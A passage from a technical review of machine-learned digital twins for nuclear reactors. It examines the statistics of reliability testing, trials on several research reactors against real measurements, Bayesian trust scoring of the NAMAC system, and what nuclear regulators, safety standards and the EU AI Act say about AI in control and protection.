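Running 30,000 simulations is practical with a few hundred cores. They would show how often the twin fails for the engineer's chosen mix of transients, assuming the simulation code is accurate. NAMAC's dangerous errors in 2020 came from severe pump failures, so 30,000 simulations of mild ones would probably have produced no dangerous errors. Trials on a real plant would avoid errors in the simulation code, but 30,000 of them would take 30,000 years at one pump failure a year.

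Software reliability researchers used this arithmetic in the early 1990s to argue that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. To show that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A single failure would raise the required hours by more than half. Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count, including each time engineers retrain a twin as the plant ages.

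The usual reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. An assessor may have other grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, and Bayesian inference can combine these with the test results. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and expects it to fail once in 10,000 trials if it does have one. About 7,500 successful trials would then raise the assessor's confidence to 95%, compared with 30,000 without the earlier evidence.

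The result depends heavily on where the 90% comes from and on whether the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine a nuclear power plant's protection system that has passed all its tests. They find that assuming independence can make the assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Simulated transients that differ only slightly are related tests of this kind.

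A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing number of successes can eventually reduce that confidence. A long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable or that the tests were all alike, and a sceptical assessor will increasingly suspect the second. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, takes the same cautious approach to a more practical quantity, the probability that the software will keep working without failure, by calculating its lowest value over a collection of prior beliefs.

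Prior evidence is hard to find for a neural network. Engineers can inspect the logic of a conventional protection system, but a network's weights give them little reason to be 90% sure of anything outside its training data. The plant's architecture can reduce the testing needed. If a twin approves an unsafe action in one accident in 100 and an independent backup fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail in one accident in 100,000. Engineers could test the two rates separately with about 300 and 3,000 trials, instead of 300,000 for the combined system.

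That saving depends on the two failures being independent. An accident outside the training data might also disable a pump that the backup needs, or the backup's limits might come from the same system code as the twin's training data. If the backup also fails in one in ten of the accidents that the twin gets wrong, the combined failure rate is one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Estimating that fraction requires trials of accidents that the twin gets wrong, which are the ones engineers are least likely to have simulated.

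## 2022 to 2026: twins tested on operating plants

The statistical bounds in the last section require simulated transients to resemble the plant's, and only measurements from a real plant can show whether they do. Since 2022, several teams have compared twins with such measurements, mostly from small research reactors in normal operation. Some of these comparisons reveal less about the gap between simulator and plant than they seem to, because one twin had an input that nearly contained the value it was meant to predict, and others consist mainly of physics equations.

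### A 5-watt reactor with two power meters

Idaho State University's AGN-201 is a teaching reactor with a maximum power of 5 watts. According to World Nuclear News' *Idaho researchers develop reactor digital twin*, work on its twin began in August 2022. The twin receives live data from the reactor and forecasts its behaviour with machine learning, but it does not control the reactor. Idaho National Laboratory, which developed the twin with the university, hopes that twins will "someday" let operators control reactors remotely.

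The twin's main purpose is to reveal undeclared use of a reactor, which could be a sign of weapons work. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) defines normal operation as any operation that the university's staff have declared. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* describes one of the monitors, an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate each reading from the rest. Unusual readings need fewer splits. The monitor works on data from the real reactor, so it avoids the simulator-plant gap, but it can only flag unfamiliar states, not forecast what will happen next.

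The forecasting part did learn from simulations. *Physics-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks to Predict Reactor Operations* (Palmer, Stewart and Shields, 2025) trained a recurrent network on 180 simulated operations, with different control-rod movements and starting powers, to predict the reading of Channel 2, one of the reactor's power meters. The network's average error on recorded data from the real reactor was between 4.1% and 4.4%. The paper does not report its error on simulated data, so the real and simulated errors cannot be compared.

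The simulator overestimated how strongly the coarse and fine control rods affect the chain reaction, by 11% and 24% respectively, so the simulated power changed too fast. Palmer and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady, by a factor between 0.75 and 0.80.

Small errors in reactivity matter because power grows exponentially. Suppose the real power grows by a factor of 2.7 every 112 seconds after a rod movement. If the simulator overestimates the reactivity by 25%, its power grows by the same factor about every 88 seconds, and after five minutes the simulated power is about twice the real power.

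Yet the correction hardly reduced the network's error, which was 4.4% after training on uncorrected simulations and 4.1% with the strongest correction. This is because the network's inputs included Channel 3, a second meter that measures the same power. Palmer and colleagues found that Channel 3 strongly influenced the predictions. A network that mostly copies one power meter to predict another does not need correct physics, so an error of about 4% is weak evidence of how well the simulations matched the reactor.

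The trial was also easy in other ways. Palmer and colleagues kept only data from after the chain reaction had become steady and before shutdown. The reactor is so small that it does not noticeably warm the water around it, so the twin did not have to predict any heating. The team is now looking for ways to replace Channel 3 with quantities such as reactivity and the rate of power growth. But some of these quantities come from the same two meters, so a fair test would have to calculate them from the rod positions alone.

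### What added noise can and cannot correct

Palmer and colleagues added random noise to the simulated readings to make them look like the real ones. Above 15 milliwatts, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.72% for Channel 2 and 0.29% for Channel 3. At lower power, the figures were 10.48% and 7.14%.

Noise in the inputs changes what a network learns. In the simplest case, a model multiplies one input x by a weight w to predict y. If the training input contains random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the average squared error is

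(y − wx)² + w²σ²

The second term penalises large weights, especially on noisy inputs. If two equally noisy sensors carry the same information, splitting the weight between them halves the penalty, so the model learns to average them. If one sensor is much less noisy, the model relies on that one. The penalty may have encouraged the AGN-201 network to rely on Channel 3.

Training on noisy data can reduce a network's sensitivity to a noisy sensor, which is the weakness of NAMAC's recurrent diagnosis twin. But it cannot correct a simulator that is consistently wrong, because random noise only scatters the simulated readings around the simulator's answer. If that answer is 25% too high, the noisy readings will also be 25% too high on average.

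### Training examples made from the test data

The research reactor at Missouri University of Science and Technology has a maximum power of 200 kilowatts. *Digital twin-centered hybrid data-driven multi-stage deep learning framework* (2025) describes a model that predicts the power at which this reactor will settle after an operator moves the control rods. One network chooses among five power bands, and a second then estimates the final power. The reported accuracy is 96% for the band, with an average error of 2.3% in the final power. The model does not move the rods itself.

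These results come from tests on measured power changes, but the networks' training examples were also derived from measured changes. The Missouri team's code creates each artificial training example by taking a measured one, moving the rods a small random distance, and recalculating the power with a formula. If the team used every measured change this way, as the code suggests, the networks had already trained on slightly altered copies of each test case.

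This would help to explain why the best classifier chose the right band for 97% of the measured examples, compared with about 86% of the artificial ones held back from training. A twin trained on simulations normally does worse on real data, but here the measured changes lay in the middle of the artificial ones, where the training data were densest.

Operators' habits probably helped too. Operators tend to choose round numbers, so the final powers cluster around values such as 200 watts and 2 kilowatts. A reactor can hold steady at either power with its rods in almost the same position, because the fuel hardly warms up at such low powers. It is therefore hard to tell from the rods alone which power the operator wanted, and a network could score well by learning the operators' habits. Such a network would be less reliable if an operator chose an unusual power or the rods moved by accident.

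The 2.3% average error may also sound smaller than it is, because the team converted power to a logarithmic scale. If that scale ran from 1 watt to 200 kilowatts, a 2.3% error at a true power of 20 kilowatts could mean a prediction of about 25 kilowatts.

The team could run a harder test with the same records by training the model on the early ones and testing it on the later ones. The core's layout changed several times during collection and the fuel used up 13% of its expected lifetime, so this test would show how well the model works on a plant that has changed since training.

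### Errors against simulations and against gold foils

Purdue University's reactor, PUR-1, provides the clearest comparison. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau et al., 2026) describes a twin that combines learned models with conventional simulations. One learned model uses the positions of the control rods to predict the neutron flux, the intensity of neutrons passing through each point of the core. The team trained it on about 2,500 runs of OpenMC, a program that follows the random paths of individual neutrons. Each run still took about 18 minutes after the team shortened it from two hours.

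The researchers measured the real flux with more than 60 gold foils placed around the edge of the core. Neutrons make gold radioactive, so the foils' radioactivity afterwards shows how many neutrons reached each one. The table includes the researchers' comparisons for the other parts of the twin.

| Model | Type | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux | Learned | OpenMC simulations | 3.62% |
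| Neutron flux | Learned | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Neutron flux | Physics (OpenMC) | Gold foils | 6.75% |
| Reactor power | Physics (point kinetics) | Recorded power | 6.89% |
| Pool temperature | Physics (fluid dynamics) | Formula fitted to measurements | 1.37% |
| Reactor power, complete twin | Mainly physics | Recorded power | 9.2% |

The learned model's error was about five times as large against the foil measurements as against the simulations. The difference between the simulator and the plant explains only part of this, because OpenMC was within 6.75% of the foil measurements on average. If the averages for OpenMC and the learned model cover the same foils, the two must have differed by at least 11% on average at those points, three times their average difference over the whole core.

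The location of the foils is a likely reason. The learned model was least accurate near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the simulated region, where it differed from OpenMC by up to 70%. The foils were at the edge of the core, while the 3.62% is an average over a million points, most of them elsewhere. The foils' holders may also have contributed. Theos and colleagues included them in the OpenMC model for the foil comparison, but the learned model takes only rod positions as input. An average over a whole simulation can hide large errors where a twin's user needs accurate predictions.

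The complete twin's 9.2% error comes from two cycles of normal operation, in which the power rose from zero to 10% and then 65% of its maximum before returning to zero. The twin calculated the power with point kinetics, a standard set of equations that treats the reactor as a single point, so the figure is not evidence about learned models. Theos and colleagues attribute the error mainly to inaccurate curves for the effect of the rods, the same kind of fault as in the AGN-201 simulator, and to errors passed on from other parts of the twin.

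The smallest error in the table, the simulation's 1.37% for pool temperature, is the least impressive. According to the formula fitted to the measurements, the pool warmed by only 1 °C in five hours, from 26.2 to 27.2 °C, so a model that always predicted 26.7 °C would have had a lower average error, just under 1%.

### One-way data and a separate rod

PUR-1's twin receives data through a device that only allows traffic out of the reactor's control system, so it cannot move the reactor's control rods. It can send commands to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which moves a rod containing indium foil. This rod displaces water and changes the number of neutrons slightly, but enough for the reactor's instruments to detect. This lets researchers try automatic control on a real reactor with little effect on its power. In the trial over two operating cycles, however, Theos and colleagues used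 the twin only to support operators' decisions.

They also studied one departure from normal conditions, the loss of data between the reactor and the twin. When readings stop arriving, the twin estimates the power from its equations until they resume. When they do arrive, it calculates

g = (measured power − predicted power)² / expected variance

and raises an alarm if g is above 3.84, which random error alone should cause 5% of the time. At one check a second, that would mean 180 false alarms an hour. Theos and colleagues therefore allow for a higher limit and for counting alarms over time before deciding that something is wrong. This is a discrepancy check against a direct measurement, unlike NAMAC's first checker, which compared one twin with another.

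Real equipment produced faults that the simulations did not include. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the extra rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false readings, so Theos and colleagues had to move the sensor and average its readings. They conclude that models trained on old or simulated data do not stay reliable once the plant moves beyond the conditions in that data, and that engineers must keep checking the models against new measurements.

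### Physics-based twins and missing comparisons

Other projects often mentioned alongside these provide less evidence about learned twins. The University of Texas is developing a twin of its TRIGA research reactor, which is well suited to testing fast changes because operators start it up daily and can briefly pulse it to high power. The university's *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin* reports "promising agreement" with neutron detectors and irradiated foils but gives no error figures. It describes simulations of the neutron flux and does not mention a model trained on simulated transients. Theos and colleagues call the twin a digital shadow, meaning that it does not interact with the reactor in both directions, and say it is not synchronised with the reactor.

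The missing figures matter because the university hopes to use the twin to reduce conservative margins at full power. Before reducing a margin, an engineer would need to know how large the twin's error can be, especially during fast changes.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Virtual models paving the way for advanced nuclear reactors* describes training a graph-network twin of EBR-II on simulations from the SAM code. Recorded tests of the real reactor exist, but the article reports no comparison of the twin with them. The laboratory calls EBR-II a test case that helped to validate its simulation models. Similarly, the comparison of GOTHIC with EBR-II tests mentioned earlier checked the simulator, not the twins that Lin and colleagues trained on its output.

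Zhang and colleagues describe a learned twin that predicts the power distribution in the core of the HPR1000, a large commercial reactor design from China, and report that it was accurate enough for engineering use. They say its developers validated it in "core simulation", so it is unclear whether the comparison used measurements from an operating plant.

### Correcting a twin with two and a half hours of data

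If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, a small amount of plant data may be enough to correct a twin trained on it. The simplest correction is a single number, such as the reactivity factor for AGN-201. A more flexible one adds a second model c, fitted to the differences between the plant and the simulator:

corrected prediction = simulator-trained prediction + c(x)

A third option is fine-tuning, in which engineers continue training the original network on plant data. Almukhametov and colleagues fine-tuned the twin of their electrically heated three-loop rig. They trained it on 30 measured sequences of five minutes each, two and a half hours of operation in total, and used nine more for validation and one for the final test.

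A network with many weights could easily memorise so little data and lose what it had learned from the simulations. Almukhametov and colleagues therefore let some parts change faster than others. The layers that represent the connections between pipes changed slowest, because the rig's layout is the same in the simulator and in reality. The parts that determine how quickly temperatures respond changed ten times as fast, because the simulator was wrong about heat losses and sensor delays. When they froze the pipe-connection layers completely, the twin fitted the training data well but could not make stable forecasts, and its validation error was ten times its training error.

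In the final test, the heating power rose from zero to 10 kilowatts, fell to 5 and rose again to 7. Almukhametov and colleagues report that the measured temperatures stayed within the twin's uncertainty bands. This is encouraging, but they do not give the error in degrees or the error before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much the plant data helped. The bands were also widest while the heater was on, when the forecast was most likely to be wrong.

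The test also avoided the twin's main weakness. In simulated tests, its forecasts were worst when flow rates changed quickly, but all three flows were constant in the real test. A single test is weak evidence of how well the twin will forecast the next transient. With one calibration case, the conformal method described earlier can guarantee at most 50% coverage with a finite band.

The data preparation also made the task easier. The twin learns from rates of change, which amplify noise, so Almukhametov and colleagues smoothed the temperatures by fitting a curve to seven readings at a time. This method normally uses three readings taken after the moment being estimated, so a live controller would have to wait for them or use another filter. The team also gave the twin the commanded heating power instead of the measured power, which fluctuated enough to risk making the forecasts unstable.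 If the heater failed to follow its command, the twin's power input would not reflect the failure.

Five of the 17 temperatures in the model have no sensor, so fine-tuning could adjust their forecasts only through their effect on the measured temperatures. These forecasts looked smooth and physically plausible, but nobody could check them. Several sets of hidden temperatures may fit the same measurements, so a twin's predictions can improve at every sensor while its forecast of the most important temperature is still wrong.

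Even a twin's visible outputs can differ widely in accuracy. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, the twin overestimated the heating power by 6.6% but underestimated the electric power in the same run by 42%, predicting 1,096 watts when the true value was 1,889. An engineer who checked only the heating power would have thought the twin fairly accurate.

### Why the plant data contain so few accidents

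Plant data can correct a twin only for the conditions in which engineers collected them, because the correction is itself a learned model and extrapolates like any other. On the three-loop rig, the gap between the simulator and the measurements grew with power. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 0.2 °C at 2 kilowatts and 0.8 °C at 4, and increases with the square of the power. A straight line through those two points gives a correction of 2.6 °C at 10 kilowatts, but the true gap there is 5 °C. The corrected twin is more accurate than the original but still wrong by 2.4 °C.

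Operating plants rarely produce data from severe conditions because their operators and safety systems work to prevent those conditions. If a pump fails, the protection system may shut the reactor down within seconds, so the records cover only the start of the accident and the shutdown. A twin like NAMAC's has to forecast what would happen if the reactor kept running with the second pump at a higher speed, and the records contain no data on that.

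The problem is worse for twins that diagnose faults. Engineers need real faults with known causes to measure how well a classifier trained on simulated accidents works in a real plant. They would test the classifier on some of these faults, adapt it with others and test it again. None of the reactor trials described here did this. The AGN-201 monitor flags unusual operation without identifying a cause, and the other trials used normal operation or lost data.

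Fine-tuning on normal operation may also make a twin worse at predicting accidents. The network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so a change that improves the fit at normal power can alter a forecast for a pump failure. Engineers can check for this by running the adapted twin on the original simulated accidents. If its predictions have changed a lot, engineers have little basis for judging whether the new ones are closer to the real plant unless they have measurements from real accidents.

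Some of the missing data could come from deliberate experiments. The loss-of-flow tests at EBR-II in the 1980s are a rare example from a real reactor. Stopping pumps or blocking pipes is safer on an electrically heated rig, although its heaters do not respond to temperature as a reactor core does. Almukhametov and colleagues plan to disable different combinations of sensors on their twin to see how its accuracy changes. Sensor failures are easier to imitate than accidents and probably more common.

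### A learned controller in a chemical plant

Learned control has advanced further in the chemical industry. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reportedly ran a reinforcement-learning controller at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. The controller adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had set these valves by hand because conventional automatic control did not work well enough. The companies announced in 2023 that they had adopted the controller for regular use.

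A reinforcement-learning controller will take some bad actions early in its training, so developers usually train it on a simulator before connecting it to a plant. Differences between the simulator and the plant then matter again, but a controller can tolerate larger differences than a long-range forecast can because it keeps receiving new measurements. If a valve has less effect than the simulator predicted, the controller can open it further at the next step. PUR-1's twin similarly corrects its power estimate with each new reading. These corrections work only while the plant responds in roughly the expected direction and the sensors are accurate.

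Errors also have different consequences. A distillation column that drifts slowly may produce a poor-quality batch before it becomes dangerous, which gives operators time to take over. Chemical plants normally also have separate interlocks that close valves or cut off heat when pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit.

The run was too short to show that failures are rare. Even if nothing went wrong in 35 days, the formula for failure-free testing gives an upper limit of one failure every 12 days on average, at 95% confidence. The run also took place in winter, and cooling equipment usually works less well in hot weather. A full year without a failure would include a summer and lower the limit to about one failure every four months.

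## 2021 to 2026: what regulators and standards require

The twins in the reactor trials described so far monitored the plant or advised its operators. Before a plant's safety can depend on a learned twin, its owner has to convince a regulator with evidence. Documents about that evidence differ in legal force. A regulation is binding, while a regulatory guide describes an acceptable way to meet a regulation, and the owner may propose another. A research report has no legal force, even if a regulator publishes it. Most of what nuclear regulators have published specifically about learned twins is research.

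### A process borrowed from accident analysis

The NAMAC team proposed a process for developing and judging twins. They adapted it from the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process, the NRC's guidance on showing that a system code is good enough to analyse accidents. Wang and colleagues, who used the process in their 2024 study of NAMAC's trustworthiness, describe five elements:

1. Requirements: the developers define the twin's purpose and the quantities it must predict.
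2. Knowledge base: they choose the range of plant conditions to study, then collect or simulate data for training and testing.
3. Development: they plan the training, train the twins and connect them.
4. Assessment: they measure the uncertainty of each twin and test the complete system.
5. Adequacy decision: they decide whether the twins and the system are good enough.

Developers first consider coverage in the second element and return to it in the fourth, when they test the coverage detector. If the detector performs badly, they change the database, the uncertainty method or the threshold and test it again.

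The process can't account for an accident that nobody thought of. The developers choose the conditions for the database and then assess the twin against the same list, so a condition missing from the database is likely to be missing from the assessment too. Lin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a twin may satisfy its acceptance criteria, but that those criteria are only as good as the developers' knowledge when they wrote them. Lin and colleagues' own 5% rule, for example, allowed errors larger than NAMAC's safety margin.

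### How NAMAC's development scored 70%

Wang and colleagues turned this evidence into probabilities with two Bayesian networks, one for development and one for operation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked claims in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that support it. The top claim in both is that NAMAC can provide correct recommendations.

For development, they rated eight properties as High, Medium or Low and converted the ratings into beliefs of 100%, 70% and 20%. They took the four properties that concern GOTHIC from the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading simulations that requires more maturity when errors have worse consequences. The belief in each higher claim is a weighted average of the beliefs below it.

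The table shows how much each item adds to the total. The 30% weight for the system's structure is an assumption that reproduces the published result.

| Item | Rating | Points available | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of the simulated reactor | Medium | 7 | 4.9 |
| Physics models in the simulator | Medium | 7 | 4.9 |
| Comparison of the simulator with experiments | Low | 7 | 1.4 |
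| Uncertainty of the simulator | Low | 7 | 1.4 |
| Choice of network, inputs and training data | Medium | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuning of the networks' settings | High | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Uncertainty of the separate twins | Low | 7 | 1.4 |
| Risk testing of the complete system | Low | 7 | 1.4 |
| Proper requirements | Assumed | 7 | 7 |
| Adequate system structure | Assumed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 100 | about 70 |

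The GOTHIC simulator's low ratings are justified. The comparison with EBR-II tests left out the peak fuel temperature, GOTHIC missed some of the measured temperature peaks, and the tests didn't cover all the conditions in which NAMAC is supposed to work.

These weaknesses hardly affect the total because it is an average, so strong items offset weak ones. If nobody had compared GOTHIC with a real reactor, the total would fall only from 70% to 69%. Tuning the networks' settings has 1.5 times the weight of comparing the simulator with experiments. It is also the only item rated High, although the automatic search for settings in 2021 made NAMAC's prognosis twin less accurate on the two databases it was not trained on.

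More than half of the total comes from the two items that Wang and colleagues assumed to be satisfied. One is that the twins have proper requirements, but Wang and colleagues report that NAMAC's developers had not explicitly used requirements engineering, the discipline for establishing them. The study's scale gives zero to a property without evidence, and scoring this item zero would reduce the total to 63%. If all eight rated properties were Low, the total would still be 50%.

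The result also depends on how the beliefs are combined. Multiplying the eight rated beliefs, as if every property were essential and independent of the others, gives about 0.05%. That is surely too low, since a twin can work without perfect tuning, but both numbers come from the same expert ratings.

No item directly addresses whether the database contains the accidents the twin will encounter. The four items about data concern how realistic GOTHIC is. NAMAC's first database, with its single pump failure, could have received the same ratings on all four items as the 2021 database of 12,300 transients.

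### How its operation scored 79%

Coverage is much more prominent in the network for operation, where belief in a recommendation's credibility drops to zero if any of six checks fails. Three of the checks are that the reactor's power is close enough to the forecast, that its fuel temperature is too, and that the sensors are working. The other three are coverage checks on the diagnosis twin's estimates of the present fuel temperature and of the past fuel and cladding temperatures used in the forecast.

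If all six succeed, the belief is the product of six assumptions:

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 79%

The two values of 0.9 are the experts' confidence in the discrepancy limits for power and fuel temperature. The 1 after them means a working sensor is always trusted. The last three values come from tests of the coverage check.

In their sensitivity analysis, Wang and colleagues varied the confidence in each of the two discrepancy limits from 0.8 to 1. With the other values unchanged, the belief would then lie between 63% and 98%. These two limits were the most influential assumptions in the analysis, but when Wang and colleagues gave all six assumptions the same range, all six were equally influential. The ranking therefore came largely from how uncertain the experts had said they were.

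The coverage values are based on data, but the data come from particular simulated transients. In the earlier example of an accident far from the training data, only 84% of the accepted diagnoses were good. Replacing both 0.99 values with 0.84 would lower the belief to 57%.

NAMAC scores higher in operation than in development, but the network for operation leaves out the simulator's weaknesses, because its coverage values are calculated as if GOTHIC's results were correct. Wang and colleagues leave the interaction between the two networks to future work. They also note that 79% may be a lower limit, since the calculation leaves out recommendations that turn out right even though one of the assumptions is false.

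Neither score is a measured success rate. Wang and colleagues did not compare the 79% with the share of correct recommendations in a set of simulated accidents, and they don't propose a minimum acceptable score for NAMAC. The method is more useful as a list of judgements that a regulator can examine one at a time. Wang and colleagues give this transparency as a main reason for using it, and the list identifies the most important gaps in NAMAC's evidence.

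### The NRC's research on twins

Between June 2021 and August 2025, the NRC published eight technical letter reports on digital twins and related monitoring. The main research project has ended, but NRC staff are still assessing whether twins need their own guidance. The reports from August 2022 and May 2025 both carry a notice that they contain no legally binding requirements and don't change the NRC's guidance or positions.

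*Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies* (Yadav, Wells and colleagues, 2022) found that current and near-term projects mostly concerned non-safety systems. It treats control as something twins could offer later. Existing plants mainly rely on controls that respond when a reading departs from a fixed set-point, while a twin could search for the best action and need less supervision.

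Yadav and colleagues also suggest that a twin could help adjust a plant's operating limits to its actual condition, though they note that this would need evaluation and approval. An error in the twin could then loosen a limit that protects the plant, so the twin could cause harm without controlling anything.

*Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, May 2025) deals more directly with training data. Chen and colleagues studied heat pipes, sealed tubes that would carry heat out of some microreactors by evaporating a fluid at one end and condensing it at the other. They warn that simulation codes can pass unrealistic assumptions on to a twin.

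The most complete heat-pipe codes model both liquid and vapour but can be too slow to run in real time for a whole reactor. Faster codes that model only the gas can't simulate start-up or other transients. The simplest codes treat the pipe as a solid that conducts heat extremely well, so they can't calculate when it will reach its heat-transfer limit or what damage would follow. A developer who chose a code for its speed could therefore fill a large database that leaves out the transients or heat-transfer limits that matter most.

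Experiments produced problems that an idealised simulation would miss. In one test, a fibre-optic strain sensor broke after 140 minutes, and badly filled gaps around the heaters raised the local temperature by about 30 °C. Chen and colleagues conclude that Sockeye, one of the more complete codes, needs further development before engineers use it to generate training data for such twins. In their main findings, they call for rigorous validation but set no numerical limit on a twin's error or on its distance from the training data.

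Their two examples, a reactor coolant pump and a heat pipe, are still hypothetical. In the slides *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring*, NRC staff member Torres Davis (2025) explains that the studies used synthetic data and that nobody had deployed the twins in the field. Torres Davis lists validation, long-term sensor reliability and model explainability as challenges under review, and recommends guidance and pilot projects. The slides do not represent an agreed staff position.

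### Existing rules applied to new software

The NRC has been checking whether its existing rules suit AI in general. In September 2024 it held a workshop on the question to prepare for safety reviews of future applications (NRC, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, later called the current regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

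In a review, the Southwest Research Institute identified 71 regulatory guides that may have gaps where plants might use AI. Four of the review's six recommendations, listed in NRC slides, call for new guidance on the quality of training data, testing for rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and testing the models' calculations and predictions. An NRC working group was to decide what to do with the recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International reports on what appears to be the same review, which found that the guides on safety-related software are adequate for AI but may need additions.

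Even adequate guides on software development can leave open the main question about a twin, which is whether it stays accurate outside its training data. An engineer can document every version of a network, test its code thoroughly and keep it secure, and the network may still be wrong about a pump failure that the data doesn't include. Guidance on rare-event testing would address this problem more directly.

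The NRC also changed its binding rules in March 2026, when it finalised Part 53, its new regulatory framework for advanced reactors, as Nuclear News reported. Torres Davis had listed the proposed version among the rules that twin-based monitoring would have to fit. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which affects searches for its later documents. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, both terms refer to the same technologies.

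### Three regulators on control and protection

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), is the clearest regulatory statement about AI in control and protection. It sets out shared principles but, according to its disclaimer, no requirements or guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two do not have to accept it.

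The regulators sort AI systems by the consequences of a failure and by the system's autonomy, which affects how much time people have to respond:

| | People can check the output before acting | Little time or opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Most flexibility in deployment | More attention to keeping the model up to date |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Thorough checking of every output | The AI must work, or a more robust system must limit the harm |

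Their example for the bottom right cell is a control or protection algorithm. NAMAC probably belongs there too, even though it only makes recommendations. In the 2020 demonstration, the fuel temperature would have peaked about 44 seconds after NAMAC's advice if nobody had acted, so an operator would have had hardly any time to verify the forecast.

The regulators state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also consider that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. They suggest getting that assurance from the surrounding design instead, by pairing the AI with the simplest possible technology and using conventional systems to restrict its inputs and outputs. If those systems let through only safe outputs, an error by the AI can do little harm.

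Restricting outputs works less well when the safe action depends on the plant's state. NAMAC's dangerous recommendations in 2020 specified pump speeds within the allowed range, so a limiter on pump speed would not have blocked them. A separate system would have had to detect the danger and trigger the SCRAM.

A system with no direct safety role can also affect safety. The regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor will too, which puts unnecessary demands on the protection system.

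### International standards and EU law

The three regulators name IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 as a starting point. Both standards cover the software tools used to develop nuclear safety systems. The regulators advise asking whether a tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether engineers can verify its output by other means. For a learned twin, the question about verification is the hardest to answer, especially for accidents that nobody has simulated.

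The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a series of technical reports on good practice and is not one of the agency's safety standards.

Outside the nuclear industry, the main standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. It defines four safety levels, and its 2010 edition lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" at the upper three. The highest level requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30,000 failure-free trials. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that sets no requirements, discusses AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

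Some learned twins would probably fall under the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies those rules to AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A twin that directly controlled a commercial power reactor would probably qualify. An advisory twin might also qualify, although the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence decisions.

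Chemical production is not on that list. A twin in a chemical plant could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

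The Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. That comes close to a legal duty of coverage, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure coverage. The developer of an accident-management twin would have to argue that simulations represent accidents the plant has never had.

### Advice or a credited safety function

Regulators and researchers differ over what a learned model could eventually be allowed to do. The cautious approach is to confine it to advice or ordinary control, backed by an independent protection system. The more ambitious approach is to let it perform a credited safety function, one that the plant's safety analysis relies on, once there is enough evidence.

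For now, the Canadian, British and American regulators advise making sure that a failure of the AI is tolerable or that more robust systems can deal with it. They expect that engineers may in time develop ways to verify AI for uses where a failure would have serious consequences, but say that developers would first have to demonstrate these methods clearly.

Some researchers are already working on such methods. In the same month as the regulators' paper, Idaho National Laboratory published *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which includes a method for estimating the reliability of control systems that contain machine learning. The case study uses NAMAC and covers a drifting temperature sensor, a fault the 2020 tests left out. Shorthill and colleagues caution that their analyses are demonstrations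 based on limited design and testing information.

Their method appears to build on LADDR, which measures how far a new reading is from the stored ones. It could give regulators a number they now lack, which could fall as the plant moved away from the training data. But a score based only on similarity to simulated data can't account for errors in the simulator, so regulators would need separate evidence about those.

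The case for crediting a twin is strongest where fixed limits work poorly. A conventional protection system has to keep a wide margin for temperatures that no sensor measures, and an accurate diagnosis twin could reduce that margin. But the twin would have to be most reliable in severe accidents, for which engineers have the least data.

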